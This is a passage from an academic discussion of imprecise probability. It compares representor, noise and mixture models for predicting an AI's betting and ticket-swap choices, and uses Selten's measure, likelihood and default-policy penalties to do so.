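A representor can also predict swaps between tickets. In the example at the start, three functions gave rain the probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, and gave a train delay 0.4, 0.55 and 0.65. An AI with this representor would refuse to trade either ticket for 0.50 in cash, but it would swap the rain ticket for the delay ticket because every function gives the delay a higher probability. With sharp credences at the midpoints of the two ranges, 0.45 and 0.525, the AI would gain only 0.075 from the swap. A trading cost large enough to explain the cash refusals across most of each range would exceed that gain, so the AI would refuse the swap too.

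The reply is that a noise model or a mixture model often predicts choices just as well without imprecise credences. The mixture model has a clear advantage when the AI is forced to choose, because a representor doesn't determine what the AI picks if it has no ranking of the options. *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* raises the same doubt about incomplete rankings of goods, which don't always determine what someone would choose.

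Selten's measure can't settle this comparison. A noisy AI could produce any pattern of choices, though some would be very unlikely, so a theory with noise counts as allowing every pattern. *A Further Investigation of Selten's Measure of Predictive Success* treats the measure as suited to deterministic theories and contrasts it with likelihood, which is how probable a theory made the data. To compare a representor by likelihood, we have to add an assumption about how the AI picks between unranked options.

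Suppose the AI must buy or sell the rain ticket at 0.50 in 20 new conversations, and buys in 16 of them. If we model the AI as having a representor from 0.3 to 0.6 and choosing by a fair coin toss, this sequence of answers has a probability of about one in a million. A mixture model in which the AI acts on the credence of 0.6 in 80% of conversations makes the sequence about 47 times as probable. The comparison is fair only if the 80% comes from earlier choices. The representor model could match the mixture by using a biased coin, but the improvement would then come from the coin's bias, not the representor.

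Sharp credences can also account for refusals. Yamin and colleagues use a general model of noisy choice in which an agent chooses how often to take each action, maximising expected utility minus a penalty that depends on those frequencies. One version of the penalty keeps the agent close to a default policy, and developers often use such a penalty when they train language models. If the default is to decline, an agent with a sharp credence will usually decline bets with a small expected gain. Yamin and colleagues note that their model even covers some agents that maximise their worst-case expected utility across different possible utility functions.

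But an agent with such a default would also decline a wheel ticket with the same small expected gain, whereas the representor predicts that the AI will trade it. The mixture cannot explain why the AI declines both sides of a free bet, because an AI that settles on one credence in each conversation should accept at least one side there. Adding a rule that the AI trades only when all the credences in the mixture agree would make the mixture a representor under Bewley's rule.
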